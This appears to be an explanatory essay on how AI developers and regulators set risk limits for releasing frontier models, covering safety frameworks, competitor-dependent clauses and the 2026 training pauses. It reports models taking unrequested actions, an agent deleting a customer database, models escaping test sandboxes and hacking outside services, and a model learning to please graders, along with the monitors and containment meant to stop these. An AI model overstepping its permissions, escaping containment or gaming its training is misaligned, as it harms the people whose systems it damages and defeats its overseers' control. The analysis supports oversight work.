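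OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies a threshold rule with a remedy, so a model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if the company adds enough protection. Its release then depends on a judgment about the remaining risk, for which the framework gives no number. OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't list the pass marks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 text clearly better than the previous version, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works.

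Google DeepMind similarly requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, for any model that reaches a "critical capability level". The company's own governance bodies have to accept the safety case before general release.

The EU Code requires developers to set a limit on acceptable risk but lets them choose where it is. They define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and they must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

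### Capability and behaviour

A capability threshold concerns the most harm someone could get a model to cause. OpenAI tests this with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The catastrophe rate concerns what an agent does in ordinary use. The two can move in opposite directions, since a very capable agent may misbehave less often than a weak one that deletes files every day.

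The harms also differ in size. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a deleted database costs $100,000, an agent would have to delete two million of them to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, but the framework's release conditions don't. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which is still far above the harm PocketOS suffered.

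In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. The document notes that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal definition. A developer can therefore apply two definitions of catastrophe to the same release, and damage to one organisation's database would be too small to meet either.

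Some of the documents do touch on behaviour. OpenAI counts it as a safeguard if a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of misbehaviour such as deception. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, its framework requires protection against misuse before external release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI. The EU Code allows developers to include propensities (how a model tends to behave) in their risk tiers. A developer could set a maximum catastrophe rate this way, but doesn't have to.

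xAI's 2025 framework came closest to a real limit. Its second number applied to MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. A limit on how often a model lies is a limit on behaviour, and outsiders can check whether a model meets it. But 1 in 2 is 2,500 times looser than a limit of 1 in 5,000, and a lie in a test is much less serious than an unauthorised payment. A developer that met this limit would have shown very little about an agent's worst runs.

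Anthropic's approach is closer to the weighted rule. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm, the pL of the example, is low both for known misalignment and for severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without anyone having noticed, and says that its protective measures would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm.

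Those words allow a wide range of estimates. If they mean 1% and 80%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.2%, but if they mean 5% and 60%, it is 2%. An organisation with a fixed limit of 1% would approve the model on the first reading and reject it on the second.

OpenAI applies its framework again when it significantly changes an existing model's deployment conditions, for example by adding major features, so in that sense it assesses configurations as well as models. But it can assess only the configurations it offers. When a customer gives the agent a token with access to the whole account, nobody repeats the assessment unless the customer does.

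### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 although tests had shown that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had requested. OpenAI listed this among the six most important points in the system card and added that "absolute rates remain low".

OpenAI reasoned the same way about the model's written output. It forecast that Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of conversation turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It called the relative increase notable but concluded that the absolute rate was low and that the model met the company's "safety bar".

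OpenAI's stated reason for accepting the increase in unrequested actions was that the rate was low. This resembles the threshold rule, under which a configuration may get worse as long as it stays within the limit. Under the safety-first rule, with unrequested actions as the first measure, OpenAI would have kept GPT-5.5. Under the weighted rule, it would have compared the extra harm with the value of Sol's extra capability, which it may have done internally.

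For cybersecurity, the company did weigh benefits against risks. It argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would give defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers caught up. It also accepted that its new safeguards would hinder some harmless users, and planned to reduce that interference later.

The first argument's weakness is that the safety bar has no published number. Outsiders can't tell whether Sol was well below it, or how much worse the model would have had to be for OpenAI to hold it back. An organisation that wrote "under 1 in 5,000" into its policy would at least know when a model had failed.

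A low rate can also mean many incidents when exposure is high. The rise from 0.05% to 0.07% adds 20 violations per 100,000 turns, or 20,000 per 100 million. In OpenAI's later replay of internal coding tasks, Sol's actions were flagged as severe about once in 740 turns. If each turn counts as a run, an organisation with a limit of one catastrophe in 5,000 runs should accept that rate only if fewer than about one flag in seven is a real catastrophe.

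OpenAI's formal conditions for the release mostly concerned other dangers. The company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised those risks. Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Such safeguards have little to detect when an agent deletes a database while trying to finish a legitimate job, because neither the user nor the request is malicious.

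### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

With Astra, OpenAI had to use this part of its framework for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof. In testing terms, it put the burden of proof on safety, so a model that might be Critical got stricter treatment until someone showed that it wasn't.

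However, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was Critical. Experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

Under the framework, OpenAI must in this case halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also promised in the framework to update it before any model reaches that level. Instead, the company stopped only some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and wrote the new requirements as it went. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. The release followed 16 days later, and the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest version. OpenAI strengthened its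 safeguards considerably, but it judged them against a standard it hadn't yet published in the framework.

OpenAI released Astra on the grounds that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of people using Astra to attack others and of Astra taking harmful actions by itself. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often to reduce misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in one set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol, and further filters had to handle the requests it did not refuse. OpenAI relied on better alignment training and on monitors that can stop a task to limit the model's own misbehaviour.

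The decision resembles adding a check to A that brings it within the safety limit, except that A's new catastrophe rate would be measured, while OpenAI was judging attacks that hadn't happened.

OpenAI also released more than one configuration. Most users got a version with restricted cybersecurity abilities, a small group of testers got fuller access for defensive work, and accounts that seemed risky got a version that refuses more. This is routing by stakes, but the route depends on how trustworthy the user is rather than on the task.

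OpenAI was willing to accept two drawbacks of monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also expected the similar system for customers to interrupt some legitimate tasks. If computing costs $1 a run, monitoring at that rate adds 20 cents. Adding it to A would be worthwhile if it stopped half of A's catastrophes and each cost more than $400.

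Under a new requirement, Astra had to pass a test of its behaviour, which OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation, before anyone at the company could use it. Strong performance elsewhere couldn't make up for a failure. After the model passed, there was a period of restricted use before staff got wider access to it as a coding agent. This requirement is much closer to the choice among A, B, C and D than a capability threshold is, but the card's overview doesn't give the pass mark, and the evaluation controls access inside OpenAI.

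At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The person who accepts the risk is therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. The leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group, so the group has less power than NASA's Technical Authorities, who can at least take a disagreement up the hierarchy. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

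### Limits that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they do little good if only one company adopts them.

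The argument works better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can't get help from OpenAI's model can turn to one without safeguards, so OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little harm. But if OpenAI's agent deletes a customer's database, the customer's loss is no smaller because a rival's agent is worse. If several developers had the same clause, each could also relax its safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer.

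Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, whatever other companies did. Time reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training wouldn't help anyone while competitors continued.

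In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives three reasons for not stopping work on powerful AI. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that it will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic alone decides when that condition is met.

Critics regard this as no commitment at all. In November 2026, The Next Web reported on a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for this race. The statement's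 organisers also cited the February change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Kaplan's argument can be correct. Suppose a company withdraws configuration B, which would have caused 10 catastrophes in 100,000 runs, and its customers can switch to a rival's A, which would cause 100 in the same number of runs. If more than 10% of the runs move to A, the pause increases the number of catastrophes. If half of them move, there will be 50 catastrophes instead of 10.

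But this calculation depends on the company's product being safer than the alternatives, and the company itself judges whether it is. It also covers only the harm from using a model. If the main danger comes from developing more powerful models, each company that continues adds to the risk and gives the others a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts part of this point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

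The calculation also leaves out the value of a fixed commitment. A limit is most useful when it is hard to keep, because that is when people look for reasons to move it. A company that may drop its limit when rivals catch up will probably face that choice when its models are most capable and competition is strongest. But a fixed limit protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure, and it is at least honest to admit that in advance.

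The two sides are closer on what governments should do. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A limit that binds every developer removes the objection that customers will go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also calls for the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Until one exists, Anthropic can revise its own limits. It introduced three new versions of its policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

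Anthropic has also moved some of its promises into a separate safety roadmap of goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal, on testing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months early. The company had earlier expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Such goals can improve safety, but missing one doesn't block a release the way exceeding a limit would.

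### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work in 2026, mostly because of specific incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller training runs and product work continued.

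Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. By 31 August most of this work had resumed, but some environments were still on hold until they had manual review or a better monitor.

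These were event vetoes. The companies stopped because the break-ins showed that their containment was weaker than they had thought, and they didn't estimate how often such break-ins would happen or compare the harm with the value of the research. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

The vetoes paused certain kinds of work until that work met new requirements. OpenAI reviewed its research tasks one by one. Anthropic resumed external cybersecurity tests under new practices, including checking before every test that the test environment is isolated. A pause with conditions like these is harder to end early than one that lasts until things seem safe.

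Neither company waited for a full explanation, however. Anthropic restarted most of its training while it was still investigating why its models had acted as they did. It tentatively concluded that they had convinced themselves that the real internet was a simulation, and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. It suspected that flawed training tasks were partly to blame. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This result supports the suspicion but doesn't show what caused the real incidents. Resuming was still defensible if the new containment works, because containment limits the damage whatever the cause.

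Some vetoes came before any outsider was harmed. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and readmitted each only after repairs. But its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use. Like the waivers before Challenger, those dismissals left the rule in place but made it ineffective. Anthropic has since been tightening the grounds for dismissing a warning.

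The overall verdict on risk and the vetoes operated separately. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described pauses Anthropic had made in the meantime. These are compatible because the pauses applied to particular tests and training tasks, while the earlier assessment covered the models as a whole. A developer that estimates total risk to be low still needs a rule that stops work when something unexpected happens.

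OpenAI has since written such a rule for training and internal tests. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, teams should stop when in doubt, the opposite of how NASA treated doubts about the O-rings.

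Half an hour is fast enough to interrupt a long attack but too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, tightened the arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, training now runs without internet access, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. In research systems, the model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would still be too slow to prevent the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's new monitor for its test environments blocks a suspicious action before it runs, which is necessary when a single command does all the damage.

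A veto after an incident can also lead to a better test before the next release. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That would put the burden of proof on the developer during training, well before a release decision. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.
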